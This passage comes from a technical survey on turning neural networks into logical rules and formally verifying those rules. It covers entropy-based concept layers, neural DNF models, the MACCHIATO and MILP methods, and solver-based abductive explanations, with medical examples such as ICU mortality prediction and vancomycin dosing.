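After training, a mask keeps only the concepts that score at least 0.5. The score equals exp(−(γ_max − γⱼ)/τ), so the mask keeps concepts whose relevance γⱼ is within about 0.69τ of the largest, γ_max. The temperature τ therefore affects the length of the rules. On the bird task, Barbiero and colleagues used τ = 0.7, and the rules averaged 3.7 terms. On the digit task, they used τ = 5 and a very weak penalty, and the rules had 50 terms, in five ANDs that each mention all ten digits.

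The program then builds an empirical truth table over the kept concepts and turns it into a rule as other LENs do.

A small experiment compared the entropy penalty with an L1 penalty on data with four yes/no features. One class was the XOR of x₁ and x₂, and another was the OR of x₃ and x₄. With the L1 penalty, the layer gave x₃ a score of about 0.99 for the XOR class, which doesn't depend on x₃. With the entropy penalty, the scores of irrelevant features fell to about zero, and the extracted formulas were the true ones. The data alone don't rule out "XOR and not x₃", which fits them equally well because they contain only seven of the 16 possible rows, and x₃ is never on together with x₁ or x₂.

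The mask can still cause errors, because it removes a concept that scores 0.4 from the truth table but not from the network. Suppose τ is 0.7 and a single hidden unit has weights 3, 2.4, 2.4 and 2.4. The last three concepts each score exp(−0.6/0.7) = 0.42, so the mask drops them from the truth table. The layer only multiplies them by 0.42, so the effective weights are about 3, 1, 1 and 1. With a constant of −2.5, this is the network from the LEN section that computes x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄).

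The truth table has only the column x₁, so the best rule is x₁. This rule agrees with the network on 15 of 16 inputs, as it did after LEN pruning. The entropy penalty discourages such weights but doesn't prevent them.

The extracted rules matched the network on 99.9% of birds, 99.6% of digits and 90.9% of democracies, but on only 79.1% of intensive-care patients. On birds and democracies, the accuracy of the network with this layer was within 0.2 points of an ordinary network's. As the penalty strength λ was raised a thousandfold on the democracy data, the average rule length varied between 1.6 and 3.3 terms with no clear trend.

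### Units that approximate AND and OR

A neural DNF model puts logic into every unit. It has a layer of units that behave roughly like ANDs, followed by a layer that behaves roughly like ORs. Truth values run from −1 (false) to 1 (true), and an AND unit outputs

tanh(Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + max|w| − Σᵢ|wᵢ|),

where tanh keeps the output between −1 and 1. An OR unit has the opposite constant.

The reason for the constant is clear when every input is exactly −1 or 1. An input is a mismatch if its sign differs from the sign of its weight. The sum inside tanh is then the largest absolute weight minus twice the total absolute weight of the mismatches, so the unit outputs yes when that total is less than half the largest absolute weight. If all the weights have the same absolute value, a single mismatch makes the answer no, and the unit is a true AND.

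To read the model as logic, earlier methods rounded every weight to −6, 0 or 6 after training, with one cut-off for all units deciding which weights became zero. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (Baugh, Perreault and colleagues, 2025) shows why this loses accuracy, using the example of a unit with weights −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6. The unit tolerates mismatched inputs only if their weights total less than 3 in size, which is half the largest weight, so it allows a mismatch on one of the three small weights but not on two. It is therefore true exactly when x₁ and x₅ are false and at least two of "x₂ is false", "x₃ is false" and "x₄ is true" hold.

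A cut-off can only keep the small weights or drop them. If it keeps them, the rule is an AND of five literals, which is true for only one of the four inputs that the unit accepts. If it drops them, the rule is ¬x₁ ∧ ¬x₅, which is true for all four inputs that the unit accepts and for four that it rejects. The five-literal rule is closer, with three errors on the 32 possible inputs, but a rule that is always false would make only four.

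Baugh and colleagues instead split such a unit into several ANDs. Every AND keeps all the weights that are at least half the largest. The program finds each set of smaller weights that adds up to less than half the largest weight but would reach half if any other smaller weight were added. For each set, it writes an AND that leaves those weights out. In the example, each set contains one small weight, so the unit becomes three ANDs of four literals. The OR of these ANDs matches the unit on all 32 inputs.

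The table shows how much F1 score the model lost when each method turned it into rules.

| Task | F1 of the model | Loss from thresholding | Loss from splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, edible or poisonous | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.029 |
| Yeast genes, next state | 1.000 | 0.159 | 0.007 |
| Cars, acceptability | 0.963 | 0.122 | 0.027 |
| MONK (artificial) | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| Diabetes, from a health survey | 0.882 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
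| Forest cover type | 0.859 | 0.036 | 0.043 |

These scores compare the rules with the true labels rather than with the model's answers. Where the model scores 1.000, the two are the same, so the drop in score also measures the rules' disagreement with the model. On the mushroom dataset, thresholding badly misrepresented a perfect classifier, and splitting recovered about nine-tenths of the lost score.

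Splitting did worse on forest cover type, where a separate neural network turns the raw measurements into the true-or-false conditions that the rules use. The values of these conditions are not exactly −1 or 1, so the guarantee no longer applies, and a reader would not know what the conditions mean. For the diabetes data, the model uses readable conditions of the form "feature above a threshold" and learns the threshold.

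Two problems remain. The search for sets takes exponentially longer as a unit uses more inputs, and Baugh and colleagues capped it at 180 seconds. They also still threshold the OR layer, because its inputs are graded outputs of the AND units, and this brings back the Booleanization error between the two layers. In one of their examples, an OR unit with weights of 3.43 and 1.28 receives −0.52 and 0.54, and its output is slightly positive, which means yes. Rounding the inputs to −1 and 1 changes the output to −0.70, which means no.

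High scores don't guarantee that a network has learned the true rules. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) compares rules learned by a related kind of network with the known logic of gene networks. For a plant gene network, training produced "gene 7 on and gene 10 off" and "gene 7 on and gene 10 on" where the true rule is just "gene 7 on". The learned pair is equivalent to the true rule, and Quine–McCluskey would reduce it to that rule. For a yeast gene network, training replaced two true rules with a single broader one, which is an error.

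Large image classifiers built from logic gates need a similar conversion. During training, each unit computes a weighted mixture of possible gates, and afterwards it keeps only the most likely one. Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, reduced the gap between the two versions by 98% by adding random noise during training. *LILogic Net* (2025) reports that, by the end of training, conversion changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. However, according to *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026), choosing the most likely gate for each unit may not give the best network of gates, even if the conversion loses no accuracy. Two versions with nearly equal accuracy can also give different answers, and circuits of this size are too large to read.

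### MACCHIATO: the circuit first, the network afterwards

In *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026) present MACCHIATO, an algorithm that first learns a circuit of AND, OR and XOR gates from some of the rows of a truth table and then compiles it into a ReLU network. The algorithm relies on Espresso, an established program that finds a short DNF for a truth table and can fill unspecified rows in whichever way makes the formula shorter.

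Espresso becomes very slow when the table has many inputs, so MACCHIATO gives it a series of small tables. It starts with a predictor that always gives no and repeats four steps:

1. Mark the observed rows where the current predictor is wrong. These marks are the residual.
2. Estimate each input's influence by taking pairs of observed rows that differ only in that input and counting how often the residual differs. Keep the K most influential inputs.
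3. Build a table over those K inputs. Each row gets the majority value of the residual, and rows with a tie or no data stay unspecified. Espresso turns the table into a DNF.
4. Combine this formula with the predictor by XOR, which flips the predictor's answer wherever the formula is true.

Suppose the target is yes when exactly one of "x₃" and "x₁ ∧ x₂" is true, all eight rows are available, and K is 2. Flipping x₃ always changes the answer, while flipping x₁ or x₂ changes it half the time. The algorithm picks x₃ and, to break the tie, x₁. In the small table, both rows with x₁ true are ties, so Espresso can ignore them and returns x₃. This formula is wrong only on the two rows where x₁ and x₂ are both true. In the next round, x₃ has no influence, so the algorithm picks x₁ and x₂, and Espresso returns x₁ ∧ x₂. The XOR of the two formulas is the target.

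The loop can also get stuck. With the target x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄) and K = 3, the first round should return x₁, which is wrong only on 0111. Any table over three inputs merges that row with a correct one, and the resulting tie makes the next formula always false, so the error stays. The final rule is x₁, and the network built from it makes the same mistake, so the error lowers accuracy but not fidelity, as with the μ network.

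The compilation is exact. If s is the sum of r inputs that are all 0 or 1, then ReLU(s − r + 1) − ReLU(s − r) is their AND, and ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) is their OR. For two inputs, ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) is their XOR. A circuit of any size fits into six layers: the input, one for the literals, one for the ANDs, one for the ORs and two for the XORs. Ghoukasian and Kratsios do not claim that the network has a logical meaning for inputs between 0 and 1, but on those inputs their AND and OR modules compute the strong AND and strong OR of Łukasiewicz logic.

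They also bound the share of all possible rows on which the predictor is wrong. With B inputs, T observed rows and at most m rounds, the bound is

error ≤ C · √( m · (2^S + S·log(eB/S) + log(m/δ)) / T ),

where S is the largest number of inputs on which any residual depends, δ is a small allowed probability of failure, and C is an unspecified constant. The bound assumes that

- the observed rows are a uniformly random sample,
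- the influence estimates are accurate, with a clear gap between the inputs that the algorithm should keep and the rest,
- each round uses fresh data, which the practical version does not do,
- each residual depends only on the inputs chosen in that round, so S is at most K.

The last assumption restricts the target to functions of at most K inputs, because the predictor starts by always answering no, which makes the first residual the target itself. One round would then be enough, given good data. A more general bound covers other targets, but it adds an error term whose size is not known in advance. The numerical bounds are also loose. For 15 inputs, eight of them relevant, and 1,000 rows, setting C and m to 1 gives a bound of about 52% on the error, while the measured error was 0.7%.

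### Where ordinary training does better

Ghoukasian and Kratsios tested MACCHIATO on random targets. Each target depended on a few of the inputs, and a coin toss set its value for each combination of those inputs. They compared MACCHIATO with Espresso applied once to all the inputs, and with an ordinary ReLU network of the same shape trained by gradient descent. The table gives accuracy after up to 20 rounds.

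| Inputs (relevant) | Rows seen | K | MACCHIATO (%) | Espresso on all inputs (%) | Ordinary network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (8) | 4,000 | 6 | 83.8 | 100 | 100 |
| 23 (8) | 4,000 | 6 | 60.7 | 100 | 93.2 |
| 12 (8) | 500 | 6 | 79.8 | 77.8 | 72.1 |
| 15 (8) | 1,000 | 8 | 99.3 | 83.9 | 72.7 |
| 20 (15) | 32,768 | 10 | 60.6 | 57.1 | 57.7 |
| 20 (8) | all 1,048,576 | 6 | 91.8 | no answer in 3 hours | 100 |

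The choice of K matters more than the amount of data. With 15 inputs, MACCHIATO did far better with 1,000 rows and K = 8 than with 4,000 rows and K = 6. This is because eight inputs were relevant, which someone with real data wouldn't know. In the last row, the algorithm had the whole truth table and still got 8% of it wrong after 14 minutes, while the ordinary network learned the table perfectly in eight seconds.

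The result with 23 inputs is poor because estimating an input's influence requires pairs of observed rows that differ only in that input, and 4,000 random rows out of 2²³ contain only about one such pair per input. Hospital records would be worse. With 90 features and about a thousand patients, two patients who differ in exactly one feature will be rare, even though patients are not spread evenly over the possible rows.

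The experiments also give little evidence about readability. A truth table over eight inputs filled in by coin tosses has no short formula, and Ghoukasian and Kratsios report accuracy and running time but not the length of the formulas. Twenty formulas joined by XOR give yes when an odd number of them are true, which is hard to follow even if each one is short. Ghoukasian and Kratsios leave out majority gates because people check "more than half" more slowly than "all" or "some". This removes a compact way to write a clinical score such as "at least five of ten".

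### Searching for the best short rule

Pammer, Fürnkranz and Sinnl (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, drop gradient training altogether. Their network is a DNF from the start, with a fixed number of AND units joined by one OR. Each weight is 0 or 1 and records whether a literal belongs to an AND. A solver looks for the weights that minimise

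number of errors + 0.06 · √(n/m) · number of literals,

for n training cases and m features. CGXplain minimises a similar total, but it fits its rules to a network's answers, while Pammer and colleagues fit theirs to the true labels.

The method works because linear inequalities can express the logic exactly. For each AND in the network and each training case whose true answer is no, the solver must satisfy "error ≥ 1 − count", where the count is the number of literals in the AND that are false for that case. If the count is zero, the AND is true and the network wrongly gives yes, so the inequality forces the solver to record an error. The trained network needs no rounding or thresholding afterwards, so the printed rule gives exactly the same answers as the network.

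On nine standard data sets, the rules averaged 99.0% accuracy, compared with 97.3% for decision trees and 94.3% for RIPPER. On each set, they matched or beat every competitor. Several of these tasks have a short exact rule. For example, deciding whether X has won a game of tic-tac-toe takes eight ANDs of three literals.

The census income data, with over 48,000 people and 130 features, were much harder. After 15 minutes the solver's rules were 76.07% accurate, the same as predicting a low income for everyone. After two hours they reached 80.28%. When the solver started from RIPPER's rules instead, it reached 84.75% after five minutes and 85.17% after two hours. Removing 70% of the literals that RIPPER had not used raised the two-hour result to 85.52%, about one point better than RIPPER alone. Pammer and colleagues name scalability as the main limitation.

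### A faithful rule for a different network

NN2Rules translates an ordinary network with discrete inputs into rules exactly, though the rules are very long. Leandro's claim that extracting rules after training introduces "an irreducible fidelity gap" is therefore too strong. Leandro also argues that a network built as a formula avoids this gap. Building the network this way does keep the rule exact and can keep it short, but then the network can only compute what a short rule can express.

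This is often a good trade-off for someone who has not yet chosen a model. It also avoids a danger of surrogates, which can omit a feature the network still uses, such as asthma in the pneumonia case. If training drops asthma from a rule network, the model no longer uses it, though it may still use a correlated feature such as asthma medication.

A rule read off a newly trained network may be of little help to someone who has to explain a network already in use. Two models that are each 80% accurate on a yes/no task can disagree on up to 40% of cases. A hospital that trains a rule network on the same records gets a faithful account of the new model but learns little about why the old one predicted a particular death. If the new model is trained on the old one's answers instead, fidelity to the old model becomes a problem again, as in Ciravegna and colleagues' black-box experiment on mortality.

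MACCHIATO might suit this second task better than the one its designers tested. It is limited by a shortage of pairs of records that differ in one input, but anyone who can run a trained network can generate as many as needed by flipping an input and running it again. The result would be a surrogate for the network, so its fidelity would need to be measured. Many of the flipped records would also describe patients who could not exist.

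## Proving that a rule holds for every input

A rule can match its network on every test patient and still disagree with it on a patient unlike any of them. LENs put "for all" in front of their rules, but establishing that claim requires a proof from the network's weights.

### Three questions about a set of rules

Wurm defines a rule as a statement "if the input satisfies A, the output satisfies B". In the simplest kind, A and B combine ranges for single values, such as "age above 75", using AND, OR and NOT. Other kinds allow conditions on weighted sums, or requirements that at least r of t conditions hold. A monotonicity rule compares two inputs, as in "raising the SAPS score never lowers the predicted risk".

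Besides checking whether a rule holds for a particular network, one can check whether a set of rules is consistent and whether it is exhaustive. A set is consistent if some network could obey every rule in it. The entropy network's two printed rules for intensive-care patients are inconsistent, since some patients satisfy both. A set is exhaustive if it leaves at most one possible output for every input. Wurm's example is the pair "if x ≤ 0, the output is 0" and "if x ≥ 0, the output is 0", which only the constant zero function obeys. The first rule alone also allows ReLU(x), so it is consistent but not exhaustive.

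| Question | Rules on ranges, weighted sums or counts | Monotonicity rules |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule hold for this network? | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Can any ReLU network obey the whole set? | co-NP-hard | always yes |
| Does the set fix the output for every input? | co-NP-hard | always no |

Monotonicity rules are easier than other rules only in the last two rows. A network with a constant output satisfies every monotonicity rule, so any set of these rules is consistent. No set is exhaustive, because networks with different constant outputs all satisfy it. Checking whether a given mortality network ever lowers its predicted risk when the SAPS score rises is as hard, in the worst case, as checking any other rule.

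### Why checking is hard

Wurm's proof starts from satisfiability, a standard hard problem in which the task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false makes a formula true. The formula is an AND of clauses, and each clause is an OR of three literals. For any such formula, Wurm builds a ReLU network whose output reaches 1 for some input between 0 and 1 exactly when the formula can be true. A fast way to check the rule "the output is always below 1" would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly.

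The network uses the unit σ, which clips its input to the range from 0 to 1. The literal x₁ becomes σ(2x₁ − 1) and its negation σ(1 − 2x₁), so at most one of the two is above zero. Each clause becomes σ of the sum of its literal units. With q clauses, the output is ReLU(sum of the clause units − (q − 1)), which reaches 1 only if every clause unit outputs 1.

Clauses with two literals are enough to show how this works. For (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂), which is XOR again, the input (0, 1) sets both clause units to 1 and the output is 2 − 1 = 1, so the rule "always below 1" is false. Adding the clauses (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) and (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) makes the formula impossible to satisfy. At least one of the four clause units is then 0 at every input, so their sum is at most 3 and the output is 0. Graded inputs cannot produce an output of 1 either, because rounding such an input would give an assignment that satisfies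 the formula.

A false rule has a short refutation. Given the activation pattern of a counterexample and the rule's inequalities that it meets, a checker can replace the network with a single linear formula and recover a counterexample by solving a system of linear inequalities. Co-NP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have refutations that are quick to check. The co-NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and no known method solves every case of such a problem quickly. Wurm proves that checking a rule is also co-NP-complete for networks of step units with weights of −1, 0 and 1.

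### What a finite list of rules leaves open

Wurm also proves that no finite set of rules about ranges, weighted sums or counts can uniquely determine a ReLU network, unless the network's output is constant. The proof uses a small box of inputs in which the output has a constant, non-zero slope and each rule's condition A holds either everywhere or nowhere. It then constructs another network that shifts every point inside the box slightly along one feature before applying the original. For each input in the box, the new network gives an output that the original gives somewhere in the same box, so it satisfies the same rules but computes a different function.

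The theorem concerns the numerical output, such as a risk score, over graded inputs. For the |x₁ − x₂| network, two rules on weighted sums determine every yes/no answer, which is yes if x₁ and x₂ differ by at least 0.5 and no otherwise. Many networks with different numerical outputs obey both rules. The theorem's limit does not apply to the Łukasiewicz formulas, because they give the output as a function of the input, whereas B can only confine the output to a region. It also does not apply to the lists from NN2Rules, because their inputs take finitely many values.

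### Encoding the network for a solver

In practice, researchers give the question to a mixed-integer solver, a program that handles linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, describe the usual encoding. For a unit with weighted sum t and output h, it introduces a second number s and a switch z:

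t = h − s, with h ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0,
if z = 1 then h = 0, and if z = 0 then s = 0.

When z is 0, the unit is on and h equals t. When z is 1, the unit is off, h is 0, and s equals the size of the negative sum. Without the switch z, a sum of −0.1 would allow h = 0 and s = 0.1 but also h = 5 and s = 5.1, so the solver could give the unit any non-negative output.

To check a rule, one adds its conditions and the opposite of its conclusion to the constraints that describe the network, then looks for a solution. For the XOR rule on the |x₁ − x₂| network, the added constraints are x₁ < 0.5, x₂ ≥ 0.5 and h₁ + h₂ < 0.5. The input (0.45, 0.55) meets them all, with h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.10, which refutes the rule. For the rule "yes if x₂ exceeds x₁ by at least 0.5", no values of the variables meet the constraints, so the rule holds for every input.

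The solver doesn't have to try every combination of switches. It lets some of them take values between 0 and 1, and if this looser problem has no solution, it discards every combination that the looser problem includes. The looser problem is much more useful if the solver has tight limits on how large each unit's sum can get, so Fischetti and Jo compute those limits first, layer by layer.

They tested the encoding on digit classifiers by searching for the smallest change to an image that makes the network give a chosen wrong digit. With 24 hidden units, and so about 17 million possible on/off lists, the solver examined 552 branches on average and took 0.6 seconds. With 70 hidden units, it finished 67% of the searches within five minutes, compared with 7% without the tight limits. Networks with 104 and 186 hidden units took an hour or more.

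### Features that force an answer

A solver can also build a rule that is correct from the start. An abductive explanation of a prediction is a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are, and that loses this guarantee if any value is removed. It passes the test that LEN pruning failed on the four-concept network, whose sum is 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2.5. At the input 0111, pruning gave "¬x₁". The abductive explanation is x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄, because these three keep the sum at 0.5 or more even when x₁ is false. With only two of them fixed, the sum can fall to −0.5.

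A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can be changed to alter the prediction while the others stay fixed. At 0111 the contrastive explanations are {x₂}, {x₃} and {x₄}. At 1111 the abductive explanations are {x₁} and {x₂, x₃, x₄}, and the contrastive ones are {x₁, x₂}, {x₁, x₃} and {x₁, x₄}. Every abductive explanation shares a feature with every contrastive one, because the prediction can't change while all the features in an abductive explanation stay fixed.

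Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, find an abductive explanation by fixing all features and then freeing them one at a time. Each time a feature is freed, the solver looks for an input that matches the remaining fixed features but gets a different answer. If it finds one, the program fixes that feature again. This takes one solver call per feature, but the result depends on the order in which features are freed. At 1111, starting with x₁ gives the three-feature explanation, while starting with x₄ and working backwards gives just x₁. Finding the shortest explanation is much harder in the worst case.

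For yes/no features, using OR to join the abductive explanations of all recorded patients whom a network predicts will die gives a rule that predicts death only when the network does. Its only errors are deaths that the network predicts and the rule misses. That is a much stronger guarantee than a LEN rule offers, but the rule can still be long. A rule for "at least five of ten" still needs 252 AND terms.

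### How long the proofs take

In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) tested this on small ReLU networks. They trained one network on each of 21 public data sets. The networks had 7 to 60 inputs, hidden layers of 16 and 8 units, and 273 to 1,121 weights and constants. They then explained 3,755 predictions on a laptop, and the solver finished every one.

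| Explanation | Features: mean (median) | Seconds: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive | 19.7 (15) | 0.238 (0.075) |
| Contrastive | 2.1 (1) | 0.064 (0.033) |

The speed is encouraging for a mortality model, because a network with 90 inputs and the same hidden layers would have 1,601 weights and constants, not much more than the largest one tested.

The proofs were long, however. Weighted by the number of predictions, the networks had 27 inputs on average, so a typical proof needed nearly three-quarters of the features. These networks often have no short condition that guarantees the answer, so a two-literal rule would usually be false for some input. The inputs were also numeric, and each proof fixes features at their exact values, so a proof about a patient aged 73 doesn't cover one aged 74. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) describes two remedies. "Inflated" explanations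 replace exact values with sets of values for which the guarantee still holds. Probabilistic explanations drop features as long as the chance of a different answer stays below a threshold, which makes them shorter but brings back a small loss of fidelity.

A contrastive explanation is short because it shows only that one altered case gets a different answer. Ignatiev and colleagues also worked out which unchanged features must stay fixed for the new answer to be certain. On the Wisconsin breast cancer data, only 6% of the 30 measurements were then free to vary, and for 39% of predictions the guarantee covered nothing beyond the single altered case. Picking altered cases further from the decision boundary raised the first figure to 9% and lowered the second to 15%.

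The proofs also miss any input where another class leads by less than 0.0001. A solver can't work with "strictly greater", so the experiment counted an answer as changed only if the lead was at least that large. This is harmless for most purposes, but in about a third of the altered cases that the solver first returned, the lead was almost exactly 0.0001.

### Larger networks

Scale is the most serious practical limit. The networks in the 2026 experiment had 24 hidden units, while the digit classifier that Geng and colleagues turned into rules had 1,024. The number of features matters too, because each needs its own solver call. In the 2018 experiments, explaining one 784-pixel digit image took about 53 seconds, even though the network had at most 20 hidden units. The explanations kept 64% of the pixels on average.

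Marques-Silva argues that worst-case hardness is a poor guide to practice, citing the simplex method for linear programming, which is exponentially slow in the worst case but rarely slow in use. He acknowledges, though, that medium and large neural networks have been a challenge for this approach from the start. One response is to use distance-restricted explanations, which cover only inputs within a chosen distance of the one being explained. Researchers can then use the many existing tools for testing whether small changes to an input alter a network's prediction.

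Another approach still proves that a set of features forces the network's answer, but the set may include more features than necessary. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) searches a smaller version of the network, built so that any set of features that forces its answer also forces the original's. The method then enlarges the network step by step, which shortens the explanations. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) use quickly computed bounds on the network's output to discard irrelevant features, then estimate how far each explanation could be from a minimal one. They report shorter explanations and faster runs than an earlier method on medium-sized to large networks.

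A network's structure can also reduce the computation the search needs. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) covers networks that add the outputs of a separate small network for each feature, much like the separate curves that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia data. For these networks, the number of solver queries grows only logarithmically. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) extends the approach to models with terms that combine several features, but reports that existing verifiers still do not scale to state-of-the-art networks.

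Translating the network into a formula first would not make these questions easy in general. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, compared seven kinds of classifier on nine questions, such as finding a sufficient set of features or checking whether a feature can push the answer only one way. All nine questions have fast algorithms for decision trees, but none has one for DNF formulas or for multilayer networks of step units (unless P = NP). A rule with 12,802 ANDs may be as hard to query as the network it came from.

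### Patients who cannot exist

A proof over all inputs also covers impossible patients. If the 90 intensive-care features came from dividing measurements into bands, as their number suggests, then "low age" and "high age" are separate yes/no inputs, and the solver's search includes patients with both. Such a patient can refute a rule that holds for every real patient. More often, impossible patients make explanations longer, because the explanations must rule them out.

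*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from census data. A model predicts a high income for a married salesman, and the abductive explanation lists education, occupation, marital status and being a husband. Marital status is redundant because every husband in the data is married, but the solver keeps it to exclude unmarried husbands. Marital status alone is also a contrastive explanation, although no real person could change it and remain a husband. Adding the constraint "husbands are married" removes both problems.

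The most obvious constraints on the intensive-care features are already linear, since each group of bands must satisfy low + normal + high = 1. If the features follow the banding described above, only about one in a hundred billion of the yes/no combinations satisfies these equations.

Yu and colleagues go further and learn constraints from the data, keeping if-then rules that have no exceptions there. This is riskier for hospital records because, among about a thousand patients, many combinations of values will be absent by chance. A constraint based on such an absence would exclude real future patients from the proof. Yu and colleagues reduce this risk by reporting which constraints each explanation used, so that a person can reject the doubtful ones.

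One can also limit the proof to a stated range of patients. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, did this for a small network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. They considered patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kg, with a temperature of 36.5 to 40 °C and a white-cell count between 7.5 and 20 thousand per microlitre. If c is the current concentration and k is the peak that one unit of the drug adds, the rule to check is

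c + k · (network's dose) ≤ safe limit.

This is linear in the network's output, so a solver can handle it. A separate proof in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical arguments, shows that if the rule holds for each dose, the concentration stays below the limit through any number of doses. The guarantee depends on a simplified model of how the body absorbs and clears the drug, and it doesn't cover a patient who weighs 49 kg. But a doctor can see at once whether a patient is within the stated range, and a fidelity score gives no such range.

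### Checking a mortality rule

The ReLU network's printed rule for MIMIC-II (stroke, high age, no atrial fibrillation and a middling SAPS score) almost certainly cannot be proved as an "if and only if", given how often such rules disagreed with their network. It is worth checking separately whether the rule implies the network's prediction and whether the prediction implies the rule.

To check the "if" half, the rule's conditions are fixed and the solver searches for a patient whom the network predicts will survive. If no such patient exists, a doctor can trust that the network agrees whenever the rule predicts death. Otherwise, the patient it finds shows what else the network takes into account. A longer condition that does hold can then be found by starting from a real patient's full record and freeing features one at a time, as long as the prediction stays guaranteed. To check the "only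 if" half, the solver finds the highest predicted risk among patients who have had no stroke. If the network predicts death at that risk, this is the most extreme death prediction that the rule misses.

The puzzle about atrial fibrillation can be tested with a monotonicity check. Wurm's method places two copies of the network side by side. Here both copies receive the same patient, except that atrial fibrillation is present only in the second copy's input, and the solver looks for a patient whose prediction changes from death to survival. If no such patient exists, the "no atrial fibrillation" condition in the rule came from the extraction, and the network never learned it. The check doubles the number of switches, to 48 for a network with 24 hidden units. It works directly on a ReLU network, whereas the circuit query that Shi and colleagues used for pixels requires compiling the network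 first.

Checking a rule with a solver doesn't replace measuring its fidelity. A solver doesn't report how common a counterexample is, and a single one may be a patient whom the hospital sees once in a century. A proof about the network also may not hold for real patients. A solver could have correctly certified that asthma never raises the risk predicted by the pneumonia network, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

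It might still have helped, because nobody would have needed to suspect asthma beforehand. Checking each of 90 features in both directions takes 180 queries and produces a table showing whether each feature can only raise the predicted risk, only lower it, or do either. A doctor could read the table in a few minutes and would probably notice any disease listed as only lowering the risk of death.
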